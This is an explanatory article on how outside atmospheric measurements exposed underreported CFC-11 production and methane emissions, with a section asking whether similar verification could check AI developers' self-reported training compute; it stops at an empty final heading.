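# What let outside observation expose false emissions reports, and whether it could work for AI compute

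## What does it mean to check a self-report from outside?

A self-report is a figure that a state or company gives about its own production, emissions or computing. Much environmental regulation relies on such figures because a plant's operator knows what equipment it has, and a regulator could rarely afford to go and count. But the operator also often has the most to gain from a low number. Checking a self-report from outside means comparing it with a second figure obtained without relying on the reporter, often by measuring the air. Scientists who did this found more of the banned gas CFC-11 in the atmosphere than declared production could account for, and researchers flying over US oil and gas fields found more methane than operators had reported.

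### Bottom-up and top-down estimates

Self-reported emissions totals usually come from a bottom-up inventory, which multiplies counts of activities or equipment by an assumed emission for each, called the "emission factor". The National Academies' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Information for Decision Making* (2022) points out that the total is only as good as those two inputs. Methane is especially hard to estimate because so much of it escapes by accident, and few representative statistics exist for accidental releases.

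Pneumatic controllers make a convenient example. These are devices at gas sites that use the pressure of the gas itself to work valves, and they let some of it out as they do so. For years US operators could count their controllers and apply factors from a 1996 study: 1.39 standard cubic feet of gas an hour for a "low-bleed" controller and 37.3 for a "high-bleed" one. Both numbers appear in a memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on updates to the national inventory, EPA's *Inventory of U.S. Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Sinks* (2024). An invented site with 100 low-bleed and 10 high-bleed controllers would then emit

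(100 × 1.39) + (10 × 37.3) = 512 cubic feet of gas an hour.

If the controllers run all year (8,760 hours) on gas that is 80% methane, and a cubic foot of methane weighs about 19.2 grams, the site emits 69 tonnes of methane a year. The operator got this figure by counting 110 devices and looking up two numbers, without measuring anything.

A top-down estimate uses measurements of the surroundings instead of the reporter's figures. Suppose an aircraft circles the same site, and its instruments show that the air leaving carries 14 kilograms more methane each hour than the air arriving. If that rate holds all year, the site emits about 123 tonnes. The main advantage of this method is that the total includes all the methane that escaped, even from equipment that nobody listed. However, researchers cannot tell from these measurements alone whether the methane came from a controller, a leaking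 tank or a neighbor's cattle, and an annual figure based on a short flight is reliable only if emissions were typical during the flight. To estimate emissions over a whole region, researchers need an inversion, a calculation that finds the pattern of emissions that best explains the measured concentrations, given the winds. Errors in the modeled winds therefore cause errors in the estimate.

### What states and operators report

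Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out gases harmful to the ozone layer, states mostly report what they make and trade, not what escapes. The treaty text on the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 7* page requires each party to report, within nine months of the end of the year, its production, imports and exports of each listed substance, along with the amounts it destroyed and the amounts it used as feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals. The Secretariat defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Parties report emissions only for HFC-23, facility by facility. On the Secretariat's questionnaire, officials state whether their country produced CFCs or other listed gases that year, and those who answer "no" skip the production form. By late August 2026, 197 of 198 parties had reported for 2024, according to the Secretariat's *Information provided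 by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). The same document lists eight apparent breaches of the 2024 limits left over from an earlier review, five of which were resolved when the party corrected its own information. Mozambique's reported consumption of HFCs went from 1,184,182 tonnes of CO2 equivalent to 652,110, against a limit of 655,255. The correction may be right, but it is also a self-report. Trade offers a partial cross-check, since exporters name the destination for 99% of their exports by weight and the Secretariat passes the totals on to the importing states. There is no such second record for gas that a country makes and uses at home.

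US oil and gas operators report their emissions under subpart W of the federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. The reporting threshold is 25,000 metric tons of CO2 equivalent a year per facility, according to EPA's *Subpart W Information Sheet*. For onshore producers, a "facility" includes all the well pads that one owner controls in one geological basin. Operators report carbon dioxide, methane and, for flares and combustion, nitrous oxide. Depending on the source, they measure emissions directly, use an engineering calculation, or multiply a count of components by a factor, as in the example above. EPA has proposed to end the reporting requirement for gas distributors and suspend it for the industry's nine other segments until reporting year 2034. EPA (2026) has also moved the deadline for 2025 reports to March 10, 2027.

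### The discrepancy test

Two honest estimates of the same emissions will almost never agree exactly, so a gap on its own proves little. To contradict a report, the gap has to be larger than the errors in both figures could plausibly produce. Write O for the observed figure, R for the reported one, and σO and σR for the uncertainty in each, expressed as a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of the error). The report fails if

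|O − R| > k√(σO² + σR²).

The uncertainties are squared before they are added because independent errors partly cancel. The multiplier k sets how much disagreement the checker will attribute to chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, an accurate report fails a little under 5% of the time at k = 2 and about 0.3% at k = 3.

For the invented site, O is 123 tonnes and R is 69, a gap of 54. If σO is 20 tonnes and σR is 15, the combined uncertainty is √(400 + 225) = 25 tonnes. The report fails at k = 2, where the threshold is 50 tonnes, but passes at k = 3, where it is 75. If the aircraft's uncertainty doubles to 40 tonnes, the combined uncertainty rises to about 43 and the threshold at k = 2 rises to 85, so the report passes despite the same 54-tonne gap. A site can therefore report little more than half of its true emissions and still pass if the outside measurement is imprecise enough.

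How strict a checker should be depends partly on how many reports it checks. About 8,200 large emitters across all industries report to EPA, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. If all their reports were accurate, a checker using k = 2 would still flag about 370. That many false flags would be tolerable if each led to a second flight, but much less so if each led to a public accusation.

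The formula also assumes that the observation is independent of the report and that the report states its uncertainty, σR. Often one or both of these conditions aren't met. The National Academies describe validation as typically a comparison with independent data, ideally with the biases and uncertainties quantified. If the outside team borrows the operator's equipment counts or emission factors, a mistake in them pushes O and R in the same direction, and the gap shrinks even though the report is no more accurate. The National Academies also found that the UN climate convention required only the industrialized countries in its Annex I to estimate the uncertainty of their national inventories. For other countries, the checker has to supply σR, and the reporter can always object that it should have been larger.

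Checking reports under the Montreal Protocol takes an extra step, because R is a quantity of gas produced and O is a quantity emitted. Some gas escapes at the factory. Much of the rest sits for years in a bank, the stock of gas held in products such as foam, and leaks out slowly. To estimate emissions from reported production, somebody has to model how fast the bank leaks, and the uncertainty of that model goes into σR. Some production also remains legal after a ban. Parties reported making almost 596,000 metric tons of phased-out substances in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and the treaty allows such production for feedstock. Finding a banned gas in the air is therefore not evidence of cheating until someone has shown that there is more of it than the bank and legal production would explain.

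### Three ways a report can be false

Most people think of false reporting as concealment, in which someone knows of an activity and hides it. Even then, the person hiding it may not be the one reporting. A ministry that reports no CFC production may be covering for a factory, or the factory may have deceived the ministry.

Omission happens when a reporter follows rules that leave something out. In *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (2024), EPA acknowledged that subpart W had no calculation method or reporting requirement for some potentially significant sources, which it had learned about partly from atmospheric observations. These included produced-water tanks, engine crankcase venting and "other large release events", which are abnormal releases that the existing methods did not capture properly. An operator could have complied in full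 and left out its worst leak of the year. The revised rule covers such events at 100 kilograms of methane an hour or more, which is over twelve times the rate reported for the whole invented site. It also lets operators estimate them from aircraft or satellite measurements, for the first time in the program.

An operator can also count everything correctly and multiply by a wrong factor. In the same round of revisions, EPA raised the factor for low-bleed controllers from 1.39 to 6.8 cubic feet an hour and cut the one for high-bleed controllers from 37.3 to 21. With the new factors, the invented site's calculated emissions come to 890 cubic feet an hour, or 120 tonnes of methane a year instead of 69, although nothing at the site has changed. That is close to the aircraft's 123 tonnes. Wrong factors can also make operators report too much. A site with only high-bleed controllers had been overstating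 its emissions by more than three quarters.

Outside observation can show a gap between reported and measured emissions, but not the reason for it. The aircraft would have recorded the same 14 kilograms an hour if the operator had hidden a vent, if a tank outside the rules had been leaking, or if the 1996 factors were out of date. Telling these apart takes other evidence, such as an inspection, purchase records, an informant or a test of the devices. The distinction matters because regulators should correct a bad factor but penalize concealment. But a bad method and dishonesty can overlap. The National Security Archive (2026), drawing on records that EPA released under freedom of information law, reported that oil and gas companies publicly urged the agency to keep the reporting program while privately pressing it to weaken the revised methane rule, which they feared would make them disclose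 much higher emissions. A company that lobbies to keep an old method because it expects a better one to raise its figure is still reporting lawfully, but does not seem fully honest.

### Training compute and compute reports

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, distinguish this total from FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia A100 running at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A compute report is a developer's or operator's own statement of the training compute it used or the AI chips it holds. Regulators ask for the training compute figure because models trained with more compute tend to be more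 capable, and so potentially more dangerous. Another reason is that developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training starts. It is a crude proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A developer can calculate training compute much as a gas operator calculates methane, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilization (the share of peak speed that the run actually achieves). An honest report can still differ from an outside measurement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An outside meter on the chips would show a 50% excess even though the developer had not lied. Reports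 can also omit compute, depending on which stages of training the rules count. The EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and other work on a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler would exclude that work, partly because in 2024 it usually came to about 1% of the total, though that may have changed as developers expanded reinforcement learning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates concealment through a false declaration from an honest declaration of something that breaks the rules, and only the false declaration calls for a discrepancy test.

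Regulators do not yet have an O to compare with R. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares compute thresholds in three jurisdictions and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of confirming that a figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Voluntary disclosures have the same limitation because they are also self-reports. One example is the pretraining loss curve published by Anthropic's chief science officer, which records how well the company's models predict text after the main training run. He noted that labs rarely share such data (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

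## How did air measurements show that CFC-11 production had gone unreported?

For CFC-11, researchers did have outside measurements to compare with the reports. Manufacturers used the gas (trichlorofluoromethane) to blow insulating foam, to cool buildings and, earlier, to propel aerosols. Emissions peaked in the late 1980s at about 350 gigagrams (Gg), or 350,000 tonnes, a year. The Montreal Protocol banned production in developed countries from 1996 and in developing ones from 2010. Total reported production fell in line with that schedule, from 31.8 Gg in 2002 to 10.9 Gg in 2006, 2.8 Gg in 2007 and less than 1 Gg a year from 2009. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) compared these figures with two decades of air measurements and concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again.

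### What the reports implied

In 2008, about 1,420 Gg of CFC-11 remained in the bank, the stock held in existing products, mostly foam. Between 2007 and 2014, countries reported making 6 Gg in total, while about 447 Gg escaped into the air. That difference alone was not suspicious, because the bank held about three times the amount that escaped.

If the reports were true, nobody was adding to the bank, so it should have leaked a little less each year, and the mole fraction of CFC-11 in the air should have fallen a little faster each year. The decline could not exceed about 2% a year, the rate at which sunlight would remove the gas if emissions stopped altogether. Scientific assessments had projected that the decline would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 2 after 2002.

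Instead the decline held steady at 2.1 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012, which was already a surprise, and then slowed. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it averaged only 1.0 ppt a year. *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), a fact sheet from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), where Montzka works, puts the decline over 2015–2017 at 1.1 ppt a year and the expected decline at 2.5. Because the concentration of the banned gas was still falling, the problem would have been easy to miss on a graph.

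Detecting a slowdown of about 1 ppt a year in a total of about 230 ppt takes very precise measurements. Staff at 12 remote sites, from the Canadian Arctic to the South Pole, fill pairs of flasks with air about once a week, when the wind blows from a clean direction. A NOAA laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, analyzes them. Since an upgrade in 2009, the two flasks in a pair have typically agreed to within 0.25 ppt, and Montzka and colleagues put the uncertainty of the global annual average at 0.1 to 0.2 ppt. All three of NOAA's measurement systems recorded the slowdown. So did a second, independent network and a satellite instrument, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021) in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, which the parties to the Montreal Protocol requested after the discovery.

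### Turning a mole fraction into an emission rate

The simplest way to estimate emissions is to treat the atmosphere as a single box that gains CFC-11 from emissions and loses it to sunlight. If B is the mass of the gas in the box, E the emissions each year and τ the atmospheric lifetime, then

dB/dt = E − B/τ.

The left side is the yearly change in the mass, and B/τ is the yearly loss. Emissions therefore equal the loss plus the change, and the change is negative when the mass is falling.

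To use this equation, researchers need to know how much CFC-11 corresponds to 1 ppt. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air, so 1 ppt is 1.8 × 10⁸ moles of CFC-11, or 24.7 Gg at 137.4 grams per mole. The stations are near the ground and sunlight destroys the gas much higher up, so their readings are about 7% above the average for the whole atmosphere. After correcting for this, 1 ppt at the surface corresponds to about 23 Gg. Chipperfield and colleagues give an equivalent figure (100 Gg adds 4.3 ppt), and *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that gives 22.6 Gg per ppt.

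In 2002–2012 the decline of 2.1 ppt a year was 0.85% of the total, so the average mole fraction was about 247 ppt, or 5,680 Gg. With the lifetime of 57.5 years that Montzka and colleagues used, sunlight removes 5,680 / 57.5 = 99 Gg a year. But the total fell by only 2.1 × 23 = 48 Gg a year, so emissions must have replaced the rest:

E = 99 − 48 = 51 Gg a year.

By 2016 the mole fraction was about 230 ppt, or 5,290 Gg. The yearly loss was then 92 Gg, and at 1.0 ppt a year the total was falling by 23 Gg:

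E = 92 − 23 = 69 Gg a year.

Montzka and colleagues got 54 ± 3 Gg a year for 2002–2012 and 67 ± 3 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13 ± 5, or about 25%. The one-box rise of 18 Gg is at the top of that range. Part of the difference comes from the choice of years, since using NOAA's 1.1 ppt instead of 1.0 lowers the later one-box figure to 67 Gg and the rise to 16. The researchers also used three boxes, one for the lower atmosphere in each hemisphere and one for the stratosphere, the layer above, where sunlight destroys the gas. The stratosphere takes about two years to exchange its air with the layer below, so losses there lag behind changes at the ground, a delay that the one-box calculation leaves out.

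CFC-11's lifetime is much less certain than the measurements, with a plausible range of 43 to 67 years. At 43 years, the one-box calculation gives emissions of 84 Gg a year for the earlier period and 100 for the later one; at 67 years, it gives 36 and 56. The estimate for each period changes by more than 40 Gg a year, but the rise stays between 16 and 20, because a wrong lifetime shifts both estimates by nearly the same amount. So the case against the reports rests on the rise in emissions rather than their level.

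A rise of 13 ± 5 Gg is 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the reports would fail the discrepancy test at k = 2 but pass it at k = 3. This comparison favors the reporters because it measures the rise against flat emissions, whereas the reports implied that emissions should have fallen.

### The gap between the hemispheres and the plumes at Mauna Loa

That result alone would be weak grounds for accusing anyone of breaking a treaty. But two other patterns in the data supported the same conclusion, and neither depended on the global rate of decline.

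One sign of rising emissions was a widening gap in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres. Nearly all CFC-11 emissions come from the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so northern air always contains slightly more of the gas, and the gap widens as emissions increase. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, the gap grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. The last time the gap was this wide and the global concentration fell this slowly was in the late 1990s, when countries were still reporting production of more than 50 Gg a year.

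Mixing across the equator probably didn't slow enough to explain the wider gap between the hemispheres. Montzka and colleagues calculated that the mixing time would have had to lengthen from 1.1 years to 1.7. That would have affected other gases from the north too, but measurements of HCFC-22 and HFC-134a, two common refrigerants, suggested that the mixing time had changed by less than 10%. Instrument drift is also unlikely, since the same laboratory analyzes flasks from both hemispheres and drift would shift both readings together. But the gap is a poor guide to the size of the rise in emissions. In the researchers' simulations, it grew by more than the measured amount in some runs and by less in others, depending partly on where they placed the emissions.

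The other pattern appeared at the Mauna Loa Observatory, 3,400 meters up a volcano in Hawaii. In autumn the wind sometimes brings polluted air there from Asia. Every autumn from 2009, air samples with more HCFC-22 also contained more dichloromethane, an industrial solvent, because eastern Asia emits large amounts of both. Starting in 2013, CFC-11 also rose and fell with these two gases every autumn, which it had not done before. Montzka and colleagues used a weather model to trace the air backward for 30 days and found that the samples with high readings had been more exposed to emissions from eastern Asia. Hawaii is too far away for this method to identify a country.

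At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 rose and fell in step with a refrigerant and a solvent, which neither an instrument fault nor a change in the stratosphere would cause. The data are therefore good evidence of new emissions, but weaker evidence of new production, because old foam leaking faster in the same region could have produced the same pattern.

### Could the winds explain it?

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so air that sinks from there contains less of it and dilutes the air at the ground. If less of this depleted air came down for a few years, surface readings would fall more slowly even without extra emissions. One cause of such changes is a regular reversal of the winds high above the tropics. In *The Stratospheric Quasi-Biennial Oscillation Influence on Trace Gases at the Earth's Surface*, Ray found that this reversal can make a yearly estimate of CFC-11 emissions wrong by 5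 to 15 Gg, which is as large as the whole rise in emissions.

Montzka and colleagues tested whether the weather could explain the measurements by running two three-dimensional models of the atmosphere with the actual weather of those years. When they held emissions at the 2012 level, the simulated mole fraction fell faster than the real one and the gap between the hemispheres did not widen, so the weather alone could not reproduce the measurements. When they instead used the emissions from their three-box calculation, the simulated mole fraction fell too slowly. This suggested that the three-box figure was too high and that changes in circulation could account for up to half of the calculated rise in emissions. In 2018, the data therefore supported a rise of about 6 to 13 Gg a year, before allowing for measurement error.

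Three years later, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, corrected for the weather directly. They fed a smooth history of emissions into two models, sampled the simulated air at the locations of the real stations, and calculated emissions from those samples as if they were real. Because the input had no sudden jumps, any jumps in the calculated emissions had to come from the weather, and they subtracted these from the real estimates. The corrected emissions averaged 56 Gg a year in 2008–2012 and 69 in 2014–2018, a rise of 13 ± 7. Chipperfield and colleagues concluded that this result replaces the earlier suggestion that circulation might explain half of the rise.

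The correction makes the rise look weaker in the discrepancy test, because the models add uncertainty. A rise of 13 ± 7 is only 1.9 standard deviations, so the reports would narrowly pass at k = 2. But that again compares the later emissions with a flat baseline. The corrected estimates had been falling by about 2% a year in 2002–2012, and if that decline had continued, emissions in 2014–2018 would have been 21 ± 3 Gg a year lower than they were, a gap of seven standard deviations. The true confidence is lower, because the decline might not have continued in a straight line, but the reports clearly do worse against a realistic expectation than against a flat one.

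*Investigating stratospheric changes between 2009 and 2018 with halogenated trace gas data* (2020) compared model simulations with measurements taken in the stratosphere. Simulations based on different weather records disagreed widely, and none matched the measurements well enough to determine how much the circulation had contributed. The exact size of the rise is therefore less certain than it appears from the corrected figure. The rise itself is much harder to dispute, because the circulation does not explain the plumes at Mauna Loa.

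### Could old foam explain it?

If the extra gas came from the bank rather than new production, the bank's leakage rate would have had to roughly double between 2008 and 2016, while most of the gas sat in the same walls and refrigerators. This rough calculation assumes that the production reports were accurate and that the bank held 1,420 Gg at the start of 2008. From then until the end of 2015, about 460 Gg escaped and countries reported making about 3 Gg, which leaves 963 Gg. The 68 Gg emitted in 2016 would be 7.1% of the remaining bank, compared with 3.9% in 2008. NOAA gives a similar result, a rise from 3.5% to 7% over ten years. Changing the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 does not remove the doubling.

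Demolition releases gas from foam, but Montzka and colleagues expected any increase from this source to be small and gradual, and to begin in the developed countries that used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s. US emissions, however, fell between 2008 and 2014. Stockpiles outside foam were too small to explain the difference. Some CFC-11 also forms by accident when factories make other chemicals, but probably not much, and operators would normally capture or destroy it. Legal use as feedstock cannot explain the difference either, because the reported totals already include it, so the remaining explanation was unreported production.

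Liu and colleagues have since argued that others underestimated the role of the bank. Inventories usually give building foam a fixed life of 25, 50 or 75 years. Liu and colleagues let lifespans vary by product and region. They also allowed for the wide uncertainty about how much gas escapes when foam becomes waste, which published estimates put at anywhere from 20% to 100%. Assuming no unreported production, they estimated emissions of 43 Gg a year for 2014–2018, with a range of 26 to 56. The top of that range comes close to the 69 ± 10 Gg that researchers inferred from the air, where the ±10 includes uncertainty about how long CFC-11 lasts in the atmosphere. They conclude that the bank explains part of the rise and that earlier studies overestimated unreported production, though their own middle scenario still includes 25 Gg of it a year.

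This challenge to the amount of hidden production is reasonable, but it fits poorly with what happened after the discovery became public. The 2021 analysis by Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18 ± 6 Gg between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise. China had meanwhile begun a campaign of factory inspections. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres narrowed to 2.1 ppt in 2019. At Mauna Loa that autumn, CFC-11 no longer rose and fell with HCFC-22, although HCFC-22 and dichloromethane still varied together. Factory inspections do not stop old buildings from leaking, and in Liu and colleagues' model, emissions from China's bank hardly change over this period, from 11 Gg in 2017 to 10 Gg in 2019. One would expect a sudden drop if manufacturers had been making the gas and then mostly stopped.

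The amount of unreported production is harder to estimate. About 4–10% of CFC-11 escapes during production and another 17–50% when workers blow the foam, while the rest stays in the foam and adds to the bank. The 2021 analysis used the excess emissions to estimate that unreported production averaged 25 to 100 Gg a year between 2013 and 2018. The upper figure is about twice what all developing countries together reported in their peak year, 1997. The measurements are therefore strong evidence that the production reports were wrong, but the size of the error remains uncertain by a factor of four.

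### The atmosphere as a store of past emissions

Much of this depended on how long CFC-11 stays in the air. Its lifetime is 57.5 years, so 98% of a release remains after one year, 84% after ten and half after forty. Emissions therefore build up in the air over decades and are lost only slowly, so each measurement reflects emissions from earlier years as well as the current one.

An extra 13 Gg in a single year raises the mole fraction by less than 0.6 ppt, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of weather. After four years at that rate, about 50 Gg of the extra gas is in the air. That adds 2.2 ppt, more than ten times the uncertainty of the global average. If NOAA had closed every station at the start of 2013 and reopened them four years later, the readings from before and after would still have given the average emissions for the missing years and shown that too much gas was in the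 air. Researchers would have lost the timing of the rise and the first few autumns of evidence from Mauna Loa. They would have needed the earlier readings, because one measurement in 2017 could not have separated new gas from old.

A long-lived gas is also very hard to cover up. A factory owner can destroy invoices and a ministry can revise its figures, but neither can remove the gas from the atmosphere. Nor can they plausibly blame natural sources. Chipperfield and colleagues point to air trapped in old polar snow from before industry made CFC-11. The amount of CFC-11 in that air is indistinguishable from zero, so essentially all the CFC-11 in the atmosphere today must have come from human production.

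Because CFC-11 stays in the air so long, each year's emissions are small compared with what has already built up. The extra 13 Gg was a quarter of 1% of the CFC-11 in the air, and researchers had to average over three to five years to even out the effects of the winds. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the finding did not appear until 2018. Over those years the gas mixed around the globe, which reduced the differences that could have shown where it came from. Scientists could tell from the global average alone that some production was missing from the reports, but not which country's report was false.

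## How was the extra CFC-11 traced to eastern China?

Once CFC-11 has mixed around the globe, an air sample holds almost no information about where the gas came from. To find the source, researchers needed air that had left it only days earlier. The remote stations used to calculate the global average rarely supply such air, because their staff deliberately sample when the wind is clean. But polluted air from eastern Asia regularly reaches the stations at Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, and on Hateruma, a small Japanese island east of Taiwan. Rigby, Park and colleagues used records from these two stations to trace roughly half of the global rise to eastern China (*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, 2019).

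### From spikes to an emissions map

Gosan is about 500 km northeast of Shanghai, and the wind there blows mostly from the northwest. Most of the time, its CFC-11 readings stay close to the slowly changing background level, but they spike when a plume from an industrial region passes. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the team, reports that most other stations, mainly in North America and Europe, showed nearby emissions declining slowly, as expected. But at Gosan and Hateruma, the spikes had been growing since 2013.

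Researchers subtract the background and work only with the spikes. The gas in a spike is a few days old, so sunlight has destroyed almost none of it. CFC-11's uncertain lifetime therefore hardly affects a regional estimate.

The winds matter a great deal, however. A bigger spike could mean that someone was emitting more, or just that the wind had blown more directly from an old source to the station. To tell these apart, researchers use a transport model, which simulates how the weather carries gas. Swallow, Rigby and colleagues (2017), in *Parametric uncertainty in complex environmental models*, describe how this works with NAME, a model from the UK's Met Office. They release imaginary particles at the station and run the recorded weather backward, noting where the particles pass within 40 meters of the ground, since that is where the air would have picked up emissions. The resulting map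 is the measurement's "footprint". From the footprints, they calculate how much each reading would rise for every unit of gas emitted in each region. These numbers form a table, H, which links emissions to measurements:

y = Hx + error.

Here y is the list of measured spikes, x is the list of unknown emissions from each region, and the error covers faults in the instruments and the model. An inversion estimates x from y and H.

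Suppose only source A, which emits 5 Gg a year, and source B, which emits 2, affect the readings, and the researchers don't know either figure. On the first day the wind crosses mostly A, so each gigagram from A adds 2 ppt to the reading and each gigagram from B adds 1. The station records 12 ppt above background, so 2A + B = 12. On the second day the wind crosses mostly B, so each gigagram from A adds 1 ppt and each gigagram from B adds 3. The station records 11 ppt above background, so A + 3B = 11. The only values that fit both days are A = 5 and B = 2.

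If the wind had taken the same path on both days, the second reading would have added nothing, and A = 6 and B = 0 would have fit as well as A = 3 and B = 6. Real inversions have many more readings but also many more unknowns. Swallow and colleagues divided their map into 149 regions to estimate British methane emissions, and the wind seldom crosses just one. *Spatio-temporal bivariate statistical models for atmospheric trace-gas inversion* (2015) calls the problem "ill-posed", meaning roughly that the data alone do not determine one stable answer.

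A Bayesian inversion deals with this by starting from a prior guess about the emissions. In its simplest form, it then finds the x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (y − Hx)² / σy² + Σ (x − xprior)² / σx².

The first term grows when the emissions fit the measurements badly, and the second grows when the emissions differ from the guess. The two σ values reflect how much the researchers trust the measurements and the guess. In the example, suppose the researchers guess 3 ± 2 Gg a year for each source and trust each reading to within 1 ppt. The table also includes a third source, C, which is never upwind of the station.

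| Gg a year | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True emissions | 5 | 2 | unknown |
| Prior guess | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 |
| After day 1 | 4.1 ± 1.0 | 3.6 ± 1.8 | 3 ± 2 |
| After day 2 | 4.8 ± 0.6 | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 3 ± 2 |

After one day, the estimate for B has moved in the wrong direction, because one reading isn't enough to tell which source caused the excess. After two days with different winds, both estimates are close to the truth and the guess has little influence. The estimate for C never changes, whether C emits nothing or 50 Gg a year.

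### Four inversions and their result

Four research groups ran separate inversions on the Gosan and Hateruma measurements. Two used the transport model NAME and two used FLEXPART, and each group applied its own statistical method. Averaged across the four inversions, Rigby and colleagues' estimates of eastern China's CFC-11 emissions rose by 7.0 ± 3.0 Gg a year, from 6.4 ± 1.2 in 2008–2012 to 13.4 ± 1.7 in 2014–2017. All four inversions placed the largest increases in the northeastern provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

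The rise is 2.3 standard deviations above zero, so a claim that emissions had not changed would fail the discrepancy test at k = 2 and pass at k = 3. Agreement among the four groups adds less confidence than agreement among four independent studies would, because all four relied on the same two stations and two groups used each transport model. An error in a model's winds would affect both groups' estimates. Inversions have usually treated H as exactly known, but Swallow and colleagues showed that it isn't. In their British test, the best fit required much stronger turbulence well above the ground than NAME's default setting.

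But an error of this kind would mostly affect both periods alike. If the models made every estimate 20% too high, emissions would still have doubled. A change in the weather is also an unlikely explanation. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* (Lunt, Park and colleagues, 2018), which used the same station and models to study carbon tetrachloride, found that Gosan's sensitivity to the main source regions hardly changed between 2009 and 2016. The paper also tested the method against different measurements. In May and June 2016, a research aircraft collected air around the Korean Peninsula. An inversion of those samples put China's carbon tetrachloride emissions at 16 Gg a year, compared with the Gosan estimate of 15 Gg for 2016.

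The result doesn't seem to have depended on the prior guess either. When the CFC-11 researchers updated their analysis in 2021, they got consistent totals whether their initial guess spread emissions evenly over the land or distributed them by population.

A rise of 7 Gg is 54% of the 13 Gg rise in global emissions. Allowing for uncertainty, Rigby and colleagues attributed "at least 40 to 60 per cent" of the global rise to eastern China. They wrote "at least" because some of the remainder could have come from parts of China outside the stations' range. They found no evidence of a significant increase in any other eastern Asian country, or in other regions with suitable measurements.

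### Why the researchers inferred new production

Old foam in eastern China seems to have held too little CFC-11 to explain the region's emissions, although the worldwide bank in foam was large enough that researchers could reasonably argue about how fast it was leaking. Rigby and colleagues calculated cumulative emissions of 56 ± 7 Gg from the region, about four years of emissions at the higher rate. The estimated bank for all of China was 54 Gg, and about 35% of China's population lives in the area that the stations monitor well. If foam was distributed like population, that area's share of the bank was about 19 Gg, so its old foam would have had to release roughly three times the gas it contained.

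The bank figure is a bottom-up estimate and could be too low. But even if all of China's bank leaked 11 Gg in 2017, as Liu and colleagues estimated, the area's 35% share would be only about 4 Gg, less than a third of what the inversions found. If the bank was larger because factories had secretly made CFC-11 in earlier years, the production reports were still false.

The location of the emissions is also evidence against old foam as the source. Foam is in buildings and refrigerators, so leaks from it should roughly follow population, but the mapped emissions did not. Demolition could have concentrated the leaks in a few places, but Matthew Rigby told Caixin that the inversions showed emissions from eastern China alone rising more in four or five years than researchers had expected demolition to raise emissions worldwide in about 20.

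Carbon tetrachloride provides more direct evidence of manufacturing, because factories make CFC-11 from it. Lunt and colleagues estimated that China emitted 13 to 17 Gg of it a year between 2009 and 2016, depending on the transport model, whereas bottom-up inventories gave 4 to 7 Gg. They also found that a new source appeared in Shandong after 2012, in the same province and at about the same time as the extra CFC-11. They were cautious about linking the two, since factories also use or release carbon tetrachloride when making other chemicals.

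A later analysis, led by Sunyoung Park, strengthened the link by also examining CFC-12, which factories typically make together with CFC-11. Emissions of both carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, and both fell one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. That pattern is expected if chemical plants stopped production first and foam makers then used up their stocks, but it would be a strange coincidence if the CFC-11 had come from old foam in walls.

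### What the stations could not show

The inversions could identify provinces but not factories, because there were too few stations and the simulated winds were too coarse. A regulator with the map would still have had to search an area with well over 100 million inhabitants.

Most of China was also out of view, like source C in the example. Members of the team wrote in Dialogue Earth that if the main sources had been a few hundred kilometers further west or south, "the puzzle would remain unsolved". The same would have applied to sources in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa. Coverage has improved somewhat since then. Two newer sites in Zhejiang province are more sensitive than Gosan to emissions from several eastern provinces, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*.

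A CFC-11 map also could not distinguish where factories made the gas from where others used it. More of the gas escapes during foam blowing than at the chemical plant, so the map mainly shows foam making, and the gas could have come by truck from another province. The carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 results make it likely that at least some of the production was in the east. But Chinese officials investigating in 2018 found two illegal manufacturers elsewhere, in Henan and Liaoning, according to an embassy letter that Dialogue Earth described.

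### What investigators found on the ground

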